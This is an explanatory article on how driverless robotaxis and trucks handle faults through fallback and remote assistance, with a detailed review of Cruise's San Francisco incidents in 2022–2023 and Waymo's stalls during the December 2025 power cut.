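# When driverless vehicles block roads or go to the wrong place: the incidents and what they show about fallback behaviour

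## How a driverless vehicle is meant to handle trouble

A driverless vehicle is a car or truck in which an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving on a trip with no human driver. Companies run these vehicles mainly as robotaxis, which carry passengers in cities, and as trucks, which haul freight on highways. Engineers design each system to drive within a set range of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, called its operational design domain. When something breaks or conditions fall outside that domain, nobody is in the driver's seat to take over, so the vehicle is designed to stop or to call on a person elsewhere for help. Since 2022 these responses have themselves caused trouble, with driverless vehicles blocking streets and ambulances, stranding their passengers, and in some cases driving on where they should have turned back.

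Most of the vocabulary for how a driverless vehicle handles trouble comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September. Its scope note states explicitly that it is not a safety standard. The terms establish whether the person or the system has each job when a trip goes wrong, but not whether a given stop was a good one.

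### One stalled robotaxi

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a robotaxi with one passenger reaches a junction where a road crew has coned off the lane ahead and a worker is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road.

The system first has to detect that it has a problem. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) collected nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to break off a trip. Many are failures or changes inside the operational design domain, such as a hardware fault, a crash, loss of internal power, a dropped radio connection, fog, flash ice, or roadworks with special signs. Others arise at the edge of the domain, as when the sensors stop delivering reliable information. They added a category for events that the designers never considered, which also includes passengers' misbehaviour. They wrote about privately owned cars, but little in the list depends on who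 owns the car.

Next the system tries to solve the problem by itself. It can wait for a gap, edge forward for a better view or plan a route down another street. Under J3016, these actions are still part of the dynamic driving task, which covers watching the road and reacting to it, planning manoeuvres, steering, controlling speed and signalling. A robotaxi that pauses for ten seconds and then goes round the block has therefore not used a fallback.

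When a robotaxi cannot find a way through a junction, it sends remote assistance a confirmation request, which is a question about whether it has read the scene correctly, such as whether a lane is closed. A person elsewhere answers the question or suggests a path, while the vehicle keeps doing the driving. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, describes this practice in a guide for its members, which uses the word "triggers" for circumstances that exceed what the system can handle and prompt a request (AVSC, 2023). While the car waits at the junction, a driver stuck behind it cannot tell whether it is waiting for an answer or has broken down. The industry's own terms for this were loose enough that AVSC (2025) published a separate taxonomy of the conditions in which a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

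If the answer does not come or does not help, the system begins its fallback, which is whatever it does when it has a fault or can no longer drive within its operational design domain. The driving that brings the vehicle to rest is called the minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may be a pull-over to the kerb or just a stop in the lane. The finished part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the international standard on the subject, sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest types, a straight stop and an in-lane stop, both of which can leave a vehicle standing in traffic. A second part, on stopping at the road shoulder, was still a draft when Kröger and Brettin wrote.

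The robotaxi then waits in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that the fallback is meant to reach. How it gets there depends on the vehicle and the fault. The British standards body BSI gives two examples in its glossary entry *Minimal risk condition*. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser scanner) might stop where it is. Kröger and Brettin point out that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available in the situation and need not be safe.

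Leaving the minimal risk condition is the part of the sequence with the fewest rules. Under the European Union's regulation, as Kröger and Brettin summarise it, a fully automated vehicle may do so only after its self-checks or an on-board or remote operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. The ISO standard goes further and requires a human to interact with the system before it resumes. That person has to understand the scene inside and outside the car, judge whether the cause is really gone, and choose whether to leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or let it limp to a better spot. If the fault persists, the rules that Kröger and Brettin examined don't cover how to get the vehicle off the road.

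The last option is roadside retrieval, in which the operator sends staff or a tow truck. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes remote assistance as appealing because it spares a fleet operator the cost and delay of sending someone to free a stuck vehicle.

Real vehicles do not always go through these steps in order. A car that loses its power supply has no time to consult a remote operator and goes straight to the manoeuvre. In what Kröger and Brettin treat as the standard case, the remote operator steps in only once the car has stopped. One of the reasons they list, a dropped radio connection, stops the car and cuts it off from the operator at the same time.

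### Why a driverless car cannot hand over

Handling trouble is easier for a car sold with a human driver, because the car can hand control back to that person. At Level 3 of J3016, the system does all the driving under defined conditions, but a person behind the wheel must take over when the car alerts them. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot are the usual examples. Neither has sold well enough to justify its cost. S&P Global reports in *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) that BMW is discontinuing its system in this year's 7 Series facelift, and it expects Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from two models.

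The handover exists because driving and dealing with a situation where driving can't continue are separate abilities, and a system may have one without the other. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows the 2021 edition of J3016, gives the example of a Level 3 car that can pull over when there is a clear shoulder alongside, but not when there is none. The car remains at Level 3 because it cannot guarantee a minimal risk condition everywhere in its operational design domain. When it cannot reach one, it relies on the driver, who may get at least a few seconds' notice, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*. A diagram in ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) shows that if the driver does nothing, the last resort is a failure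 mitigation strategy such as stopping in the lane. The companion diagram for Level 4 shows a complete power failure, after which the system reaches a minimal risk condition without human intervention.

Robotaxis and driverless trucks belong to Level 4. The new edition's short description of that level is "Automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk", though SAE International cautions that these short descriptions are not the definitions. A robotaxi passenger has no duty to drive and may be asleep, drunk or unlicensed, and many trips have no passenger. The system therefore has to be able to complete the fallback alone, even when remote assistance does not respond.

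A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found a circularity in the 2021 edition's treatment of minimal risk conditions. If such a condition is whatever state a given system can manage in the circumstances, every system always achieves one. A car that can do no better than stop in its lane would then qualify for Level 4, and no system would be left in Level 3. The post proposes separating the *attainable* condition, which is the best that the system can do, from the *expected* one, which depends only on the surroundings and the parts of the vehicle other than the driving system. A car with a broken driveshaft in heavy traffic cannot reach the shoulder whoever drives it, so stopping in the lane satisfies both conditions. A car that has lost critical sensors in a collision with a deer could physically reach the shoulder, but its driving system cannot find the way. Stopping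 in the lane may still be the best option left, but the system has failed to achieve the expected condition.

Under this proposal, the robotaxi at the roadworks has sound wheels, brakes and motor. If there was a free kerb twenty metres back, the attainable condition is a stop in the junction and the expected one is a stop at the kerb. The difference counts as the system's failure, however cautious the stop looked. One weakness of the proposal, acknowledged in its text, is that someone has to draw the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is not obvious which side a brake actuator falls on. This hardly matters for most of the incidents since 2022, because the cars were mechanically fine.

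### Remote assistance and remote driving

Operators and their critics often mean different things when they discuss the people in the control room, so each of the two kinds of help needs an example.

In remote assistance, a robotaxi stopped at traffic cones sends pictures to a human assistant, who sees that a worker is directing traffic into the opposite lane and draws a path around the cones on a screen. The car checks the path against its sensor data, waits for an oncoming van to pass and moves when there is a gap. If a child runs out, the car itself brakes. In remote driving, the assistant uses a steering wheel and pedals to control the car over a data link. The assistant then has to see the child and brake, and any delay in the link adds to their reaction time.

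The British definitions in BSI (2023) exclude driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. A person counts as a remote driver if they perform any one of steering, braking, accelerating or removing a brake from beyond line of sight, or if they monitor the road ready to step in at once. Someone who watches a video feed with a finger on a stop button is therefore a remote driver, even if they never press it.

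European law calls much the same helper a remote intervention operator. The French transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2024) quotes the regulation as saying that this operator does not drive the vehicle. United Nations negotiators could not agree on separate definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A drafting proposal listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would use both terms for cases where the system needs support with a tactical decision but continues to do all of the driving.

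When a car's driving system has crashed or will not accept advice, an assistant who can only advise cannot help. Someone must then drive the car, remotely or from inside, or tow it. This problem recurs across the incidents.

### Where the sequence breaks

The documented cases sort into three failures, according to the step at which the sequence went wrong.

Sometimes the vehicle stops where stopping does harm. The minimal risk condition is based on the idea that a stopped car is less likely to hit anything. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) object that this assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. Their starkest case comes from Austin, Texas, where a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away by hand. The car hit nobody, so it did well if judged only on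 avoiding collisions.

The stop itself can also be tolerable but last too long because nobody releases the vehicle. A car that is a nuisance after a minute in a traffic lane has closed the street after half an hour. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. An incident like that is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables many vehicles at once. It affects the release step most because all the cars need the same few people at the same time. Redundant parts in each car don't protect against a failure in a shared mobile network or control room.

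The opposite failure occurs when a vehicle does not recognise that it should stop or turn back, so the fallback never starts. Tandon and colleagues cite examples from a 2024 hearing in California of driverless cars that "drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires". The vehicle does not request confirmation in such a case, so extra remote staff would help only if somebody happened to be watching. The driving system itself has to be fixed. In the United States, the company may do this through a software recall, which is a formal safety recall carried out by updating the vehicles' software.

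Counting only stoppages is misleading because a change that reduces them can increase other failures. If engineers make a vehicle more likely to keep driving, it will block fewer junctions but enter more flooded streets, and making it quicker to stop has the opposite effect.

A trip can also go wrong while every driving function works. Choosing the destination is not part of the dynamic driving task. The destination comes from a passenger's booking or from the operator's dispatch software, which also handles repositioning (sending empty vehicles to charging, parking or areas where the operator expects demand). If fifty empty cars are sent to the same dead-end street, each may drive there safely and legally, with no sensor detecting a fault. The fallback sequence has no step for this because it starts when a trip cannot continue, and these trips can. BSI's definition of remote assistance allows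 a person to give the system revised goals, but someone must first notice that the goal is wrong.

### The operators

Six companies account for most of the cases.

- Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis in several American cities, among them San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.
- Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, with Wuhan among its main cities.
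- Tesla, the electric-car maker, began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat.
- Zoox, owned by Amazon, builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal plans of July 2026 include letting it deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026); that is a ceiling, not the size of its fleet.
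- Aurora develops driverless trucks and began hauling freight with them on Texas highways in the spring of 2025.
- Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco until October 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so its fleet today is zero.

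## Cruise in San Francisco, 2022 and 2023

Cruise opened driverless rides to selected members of the public in San Francisco in early 2022, using Chevrolet Bolts that still had steering wheels. The cars ran from 10 pm to 6 am over about 70 percent of the city, and Cruise had no permission to run them in rain or fog, according to WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022).

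### The stalls of May and June 2022

On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the passengers inside, or open the system they normally used to steer stopped cars to the side of the road. The available description does not make clear whether staff used that system to drive the cars or only to suggest a path. WIRED, whose reporter had seen internal documentation of the outage, wrote that the cars sat stopped in the street. A Cruise spokesperson said the cars "were able to move over" using their fallback systems, but did not answer questions about other times cars had stopped in traffic. Neither WIRED nor the spokesperson gave the number of cars. The San Francisco fleet had fewer than 100 that September, according to CBS News' *San Francisco slams GM Cruise plan to add 5,000 robotaxis*.

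That month an anonymous Cruise employee wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses commercial passenger services in the state. The employee alleged that Cruise lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity" and could sometimes recover them only by tow truck. On 2 June the commission gave Cruise permission to charge fares. It did not tell WIRED whether it had taken the letter into account.

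A larger stall followed on the night of 28 June. Within an hour and a half, nearly 60 cars across the city lost contact with a company server and stopped working, according to internal messages that WIRED saw. The worst jam was on Gough Street, a major one-way road, near the junction with Fulton Street. The city later put the number of cars there at 13. The San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) quotes an eyewitness who saw as many as 20 standing there for about two hours. On either count, most of the disabled cars were elsewhere. Near Golden Gate Park, Cruise cars boxed in a driver named Calvin Hu, another motorist and a paratransit bus, and Hu got out by driving over the median kerb.

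Cruise recovered the cars partly by sending staff to move them. The best account of the work on Gough Street is a Reddit post, repeated in The Drive's *A swarm of self-driving Cruise taxis blocked San Francisco traffic for hours*. The first employee arrived after about 20 minutes and put out warning triangles, and a team of six or seven eventually moved the cars manually. A team that size could not drive away all 13 cars at once, which partly explains why it took hours. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* describes a mix of remote assistance and manual retrieval, so elsewhere the data link presumably came back before staff arrived.

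California requires a driverless operator to certify that it has a two-way link between each car and a remote employee. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told WIRED that losing the link might breach Cruise's permits. The link is meant as a safeguard, but in both outages it was also a weak point, because remote staff needed it to move the stopped cars.

### What the city counted

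San Francisco learned of the problem mainly from 911 calls. Between 28 May and 5 September 2022 it received 28 emergency calls about Cruise cars, a third of them about several cars stalled across several lanes. The city reported the calls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. NHTSA was then considering General Motors' request for an exemption for the Origin, a planned Cruise vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. CBS News reported that the city also complained that a dispatcher had called Cruise four times in six minutes in August and nobody had answered.

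Cruise had told city officials that when a car could not determine the best response, it fell back to a minimal risk condition, and only field staff on the street could then move it. Someone could get into a Bolt and drive it away, but the city understood that an Origin would need a tow truck.

Cruise defended the stops as caution. In Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), it said that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause because they are designed to avoid acting when the safest path is unclear. In August 2023, a Cruise car carrying a television reporter stopped diagonally across two lanes of 19th Avenue, which carries more than 100,000 vehicles a day, and stayed there for 20 minutes. Cruise said that the car had met an "unexpected construction zone" and that stopping was better than making several lane changes. But in a filing to NHTSA that same month, the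 City and County of San Francisco (2023) pointed out that the roadworks had begun in late 2020.

By 16 August 2023 the city had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars, compared with 48 in its September 2022 filing. The two counts are not directly comparable, because in between Cruise expanded its service and the city started collecting reports from bus drivers, firefighters and road crews. The city also widened its definition from cars that stopped in a lane to include cars that drove badly. The city gave no rate per mile. The count is also too low, because many police officers and school crossing guards saw incidents but had no time to write them up.

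Among the incidents where the city knew the street, over a quarter were in junctions or crosswalks, and more than three-quarters were on streets with public transit. In September 2022, a Cruise car nearly collided with a light rail train at a four-way stop and blocked the train, which had about 140 people on board, for seven minutes.

Cruise and the city also disagreed about what to count. Drivers who gave up waiting behind a car that hesitated at traffic cones considered it stalled, but Cruise did not class this as a minimal risk condition. Cruise preferred to report only the cars that staff had to retrieve physically, which would leave out a car that blocked a fire engine for ten minutes and then drove off. The city suspected that the retrieved cars were the smallest group that mattered.

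The fire department had the strongest complaint, having documented more than 43 incidents of Cruise cars interfering with its crews by mid-August 2023. On 26 July a car drove into an active fire scene, and it took 30 minutes for anyone to direct it out remotely. Two days later a car partly blocked a lane beside a parked fire engine, did not follow firefighters' directions and took 17 minutes to clear. Firefighters can wave a human driver out of the way, but to move a Cruise car they often had to go through the city's emergency radio system to reach one of the company's remote assistance staff, whom Cruise called remote advisors. The advisor might then need several exchanges with the car's driving system before it moved, and a passenger trying to redirect the car would add to the delay. "Our folks cannot be paying attention to an autonomous vehicle," the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said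 at an August hearing, according to Michigan Public (2023).

In other incidents, cars kept driving when they should have stopped. On 17 May 2023 a Cruise car entered a street construction site and halted only when a flagger stepped in front of it. It then left, circled the block and returned to the site twice.

It was hard for outsiders to judge how much the fleet relied on its remote staff. NHTSA had asked Cruise about its vehicle retrievals and the timing of its responses to incidents, but the figures were redacted from the public version of the answers. City officials showed the redacted pages at a CPUC hearing on 7 August, in the slides for the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The city's own records showed stops lasting from minutes to hours. When officials reviewed sample incidents with Cruise and Waymo, both companies partly blamed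 errors by remote advisors. A car can therefore request help promptly and still be delayed by a slow or wrong answer.

Federal investigators took a milder view of the stoppages. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking and "immobilizations", and it gathered data from Cruise and five other operators. None of the immobilisations it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) concludes that the risk depended heavily on where a car stopped. The agency closed the case in August 2024 on the basis of a software recall for unexpected braking. Cruise (2024) filed the recall at NHTSA's request but disagreed with the agency's conclusion. The recall did not address cars stuck in traffic lanes. The city had complained about delays to fire engines and buses, which a count of crashes would not include.

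### North Beach, August 2023

In March 2023, General Motors and Cruise assured NHTSA that they had seen no clusters on the scale of June 2022 since making technical and operational fixes. But the City and County of San Francisco recorded incidents involving eight or more cars on 11 and 12 May, and on 16 May three cars blocked the way in and out of a fire station. The city's table of incidents involving more than one Cruise car since September 2022 adds up to 28, although the accompanying text gives 21. Of the 28, 17 involved only two cars.

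On 10 August the CPUC voted 3–1 to let robotaxi companies carry paying passengers around the clock, as Popular Science's *Cruise’s self-driving taxis are causing chaos in San Francisco* reported. The following night, ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach.

Cruise first blamed this stall on the mobile network, saying that a large festival had "posed wireless bandwidth constraints" (quoted in Autoblog's *10 Cruise robotaxis create an autonomous traffic jam in San Francisco*, 2023). The festival was in Golden Gate Park, more than four miles away. On 16 August the company withdrew that explanation. According to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), it said instead that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for a remote advisor. More pedestrians touched the car, which prolonged the wait, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off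 passengers queued behind it. All the cars were moving again after about 15 minutes.

Cruise maintained that the bandwidth problem had affected a different set of stalls that night, as festival-goers left the park. The slow data link delayed the advisors' guidance to those cars, and field staff had to move several of them.

The two explanations call for different repairs. An overloaded network is a common-cause failure, and the fix is a better connection or cars that can operate longer without one. If one car stopped and the rest queued behind it, a perfect network would not have prevented the jam, though routing the other cars around it might have. City officials doubted the revised explanation because cars had stopped on both Grant Avenue and Vallejo Street, and they could not see from the videos how one touched car would have backed up both. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of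 Supervisors, told KTVU that the cause made little difference, since Cruise admitted that its remote staff could not reach the cars in time.

The cars' design supports his point. General Motors and Cruise had told NHTSA that the Origin would carry SIM cards from all three major mobile carriers. If it still lost its connection, it would keep driving by itself for a set period (the length is blacked out), unless it needed to call remote assistance or customer support. Cruise also told KTVU that its existing cars could operate without their remote advisors. That works on a quiet street where the car doesn't need help. A festival crowd creates more situations in which the car needs help, while the crowd's phones use up bandwidth and slow that help down.

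The fire department said that on 14 August 2023 two Cruise cars had blocked lanes and delayed an ambulance on a call in which a pedestrian died. Cruise disputed this (S&P Global AutoTechInsight, *Cruise disputes claim to delay first responders in pedestrian fatality incident*). Later that month, Cruise agreed to take half of its San Francisco robotaxis off the streets after a collision between one of its cars and a fire engine on its way to an emergency (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s*).

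### The collision of 2 October 2023

On 2 October a human-driven car travelling beside a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian. The impact threw her across that car and onto the road directly ahead of the Cruise car, which swerved slightly to the right and braked hard but still hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still caught and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with injuries.

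The second movement was programmed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a part of the software called the Collision Detection Subsystem, which detects collisions and selects the response. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay put, depending on who or what else was involved, where the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. Cruise wanted the response to minimise both danger and disruption after a crash. After a scrape along the side, moving is usually the better choice, because the other vehicle is next to the car rather than in front of it, and a car left standing in a live lane can be hit again.

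The software classified this collision as a side impact, so it ordered the pull-over. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for the company, found several errors behind the decision: the system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position (Carrier Management, 2024). Staying put would have been the safest response to uncertainty about any of these facts, but the software registered no uncertainty and followed its rule for side impacts.

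The city's complaints about blocked lanes were probably not the reason Cruise programmed its cars to clear the road. The recall covers software going back to 26 October 2021, about seven months before the city noticed the rise in emergency calls.

The recall applied to 950 copies of the driving system. Its remedy was an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem, and Cruise stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The filing contains no new rule for deciding when to stay and when to move, so an outsider cannot tell how the software would treat a slightly different crash, say one with a cyclist under the rear wheels. (The wider choice between stopping in place and pulling over comes up again later, in the comparison of designs.)

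Cruise also estimated that the fault might cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 10 million miles a year could have one such collision every one to ten years on average. The estimate is rough and comes from Cruise's own review of driving data and simulations, but it shows that a company could test on ordinary roads for years without seeing the case that its post-crash rule gets wrong.

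### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), NHTSA and the city the next day, briefed the CPUC, and filed the crash report that NHTSA requires. The central dispute became whether Cruise had told them about the dragging. According to Cruise's later summary, the DMV held that the company had failed to disclose at the meeting that its car had pulled forward after the first impact and dragged the pedestrian.

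Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with the CPUC in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers found that Cruise had tried to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging. Only part of it got through because of "internet connectivity issues", according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Some employees knew about the dragging before the meetings but did not tell the colleagues responsible for explaining the crash. Those colleagues learned of it while watching the video with the officials (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

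Cruise told the press and the public less. Even after Cruise officials knew what the full video showed, they did not correct or add to what they had told reporters. Company leaders were preoccupied with making sure the media knew that another car had hit the woman first, which was true but left out the part of the crash that Cruise's own software had caused.

Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise was paying, concluded that the evidence it had reviewed "does not establish" that leaders or employees set out to mislead regulators, as quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. This is a limited clearance, and the DMV's practical complaint still stands, because an official has not been told what happened if they see only part of a video over a bad connection and nobody describes the ending aloud.

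### Suspension and exit

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Two days later the company paused driverless operations everywhere, citing its new estimate of the risk, the DMV's decision and the need to rebuild trust. In mid-November Cruise (2023) announced a pause in US driving with people at the wheel as well, which affected roughly 70 vehicles. By then it had installed the collision update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to the road.

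General Motors then withdrew from robotaxis in December 2024. NHTSA was still investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, a case it had opened two weeks after the dragging. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed the case on 14 January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's end of operations, which left no version of its driving system on public roads.

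## Waymo in San Francisco: the power cut of December 2025 and the fireworks of July 2026

Cruise had fewer than 100 cars in San Francisco in 2022, when they began to stall in groups. By December 2025 Waymo was running about 1,000 there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Before the large power cut of 20 December, Waymo's cars had coped with dead traffic lights only in small outages.

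### The evening of 20 December 2025

On Saturday 20 December, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, about 130,000 customers of the local utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). PG&E said the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo (2026) later said in a filing to the CPUC that some traffic lights had gone dark as early as noon.

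Most of the Waymo cars coped with the power cut for the first few hours, but one obstructed firefighters responding to the substation fire. Dispatch records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) show that the first fire crew arrived at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to spend time moving it so that other engines could get in. The city's transport agency filed the comments on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments as well.

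Around 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back to its depot because its facilities had also lost power, but it kept taking bookings. At 4 pm its press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that the service was still running and the company was monitoring the situation, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a Chronicle story.

At about 5 pm the problem spread, and Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking, some of them in the middle of the junction. Mission Local (2025) described groups of two to five cars stalled at corners across the city in the rain. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm for the area around Natoma and 7th streets met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come.

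At 5:32 pm firefighters responded to a building fire near Grant Avenue. The city messaged the robotaxi companies to avoid the area, then messaged them again five minutes later. But a Waymo car was blocking all of Grant Avenue, and one fire unit could not get past. A dispatcher who called the hotline at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. By then the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the fire engine.

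Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and directed its cars to pull over so it could return them to depots in waves. It announced the suspension a little after 7 pm. Lurie apparently didn't hear promptly either. At 8:24 pm, after a phone call, Mawakana texted him that all locations were clear and apologised for the "disconnect". The city received most of its reports of blocked streets between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Even without passengers, the cars still had to get through the same dark junctions to reach a depot.

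Tow-truck operators spent hours removing Waymo cars. The service came back on Sunday afternoon, except in areas still without power. PG&E had reconnected 110,000 customers by that day, and 21,000 were still without power, according to Transport Topics (2025).

### Waymo's explanation

Waymo gave its first full account on 23 December in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, so it stops, waits its turn and crosses. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

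In some cases, however, the car sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and stays where it is until a person answers. The answer usually comes promptly. On 20 December, requests came in faster than staff could deal with them, and some cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion. Waymo said it had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

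So the cars were still working, and many were probably waiting for an answer, which is the step before a fallback. In its accounts, Waymo mentions no time limit after which a car would stop waiting and look for a kerb.

The requests surged about two hours after the outage had peaked. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the problem came from a combination of the outage's persistence into the evening, its scale and the cars' cautious approach to dark signals, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Night had also fallen, it was raining, and people on foot were crossing wherever they could. A passenger named Riva, an engineer who works on artificial intelligence, sat in a stuck car for a couple of minutes and thought the crowd in front of it had confused it. Waymo has not published a breakdown of the requests by cause.

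Between December and March the company announced these changes:

- **Outage information for the cars.** Staff can mark a region as blacked out. Jain said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark signal, as Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported.
- **An internal alarm.** A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now alerts staff, so that they can act sooner. Waymo had this working by the end of January.
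- **More capacity for emergencies.** Waymo promised better staffing for large incidents, more training for the people who answer the hotline, and a triage system for deciding which problems to handle first.
- **Closer contact with the city.** Waymo undertook to keep a line open during large events, to coordinate its emergency plans with the mayor's team and to update the training it gives to firefighters and police.

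William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance in the Chronicle's story and argued that the cars could have cleared the jams if they had been free to go without waiting for a person to confirm. Waymo has moved in that direction. Removing the confirmation step prevents the backlog, but it also removes a check on a car that has misread a junction. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can do without that check, though the evidence is weaker because Waymo hasn't said how many of those crossings a person confirmed first.

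### Two criticisms

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure", Fortune reported, because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He did not think the cars' software had failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

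Waymo's own timeline supports him. The company suspended service almost an hour after the surge in requests and almost three hours after it first recalled cars. At the March hearing, Waymo's staff gave two reasons for the delay. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, said its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips in progress. The company also found that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

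The first reason explains why Waymo let existing trips finish, but not why it accepted new ones. The second is stronger, since nobody at 3 pm could be sure that the lights would still be out at 7 pm. Still, stopping early would have caused little disruption compared with what followed, and the cars would have returned to their depots while remote staff had time to answer their requests for help. But a fleet that returns all at once also causes a jam, and one widely shared video showed Waymo cars sitting with their blinkers on outside the depot at 14th and Folsom streets.

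Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had questioned whether Cruise's lost data links breached its permits, was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He wrote about them in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free the cars in a particular order. If five cars stand in a line and only the first has open road ahead, answering the third car's request doesn't help until someone has dealt with the two in front. Smith suggested that freeing cars in the right order is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent rather than as part of a fleet.

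He also speculated that the industry's methods for ranking, assigning and reassigning requests are poor, and that a bad method can cause spiralling delays, worse than those from a staff shortage alone. Waymo has not confirmed that this happened. The triage system it later announced suggests that its old way of ordering problems could have been better.

Koopman's criticism and Smith's lead to different remedies. If the fault lay in the decision to keep operating, Waymo needs a rule for suspending service early. But if it lay in treating the cars individually, they will still jam as they return to their depots, even if Waymo suspends service early.

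Smith's third point was that the definition of a minimal risk condition sets no minimum standard, which the Stanford post of 2022 had also criticised. He argued that if a car awaiting help pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, its system arguably belongs in Level 3, not Level 4. Human drivers take turns at a junction when the traffic lights are out, so the cars that stood there waiting for an answer nearly fit his description.

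### What the regulator and the city established

The CPUC questioned Waymo at a conference on 9 January 2026. Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, declined to say how many times its cars had stopped and called the number a trade secret. He said a rival could combine it with a map of the dark traffic lights to work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. The judge, Robert Mason, asked whether even the number alone was confidential, and Stoddard said it was. Mason pointed out that the commission had never ruled on that claim, according to the transcript in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Stoddard's answer drew some sceptical chuckles from the audience.

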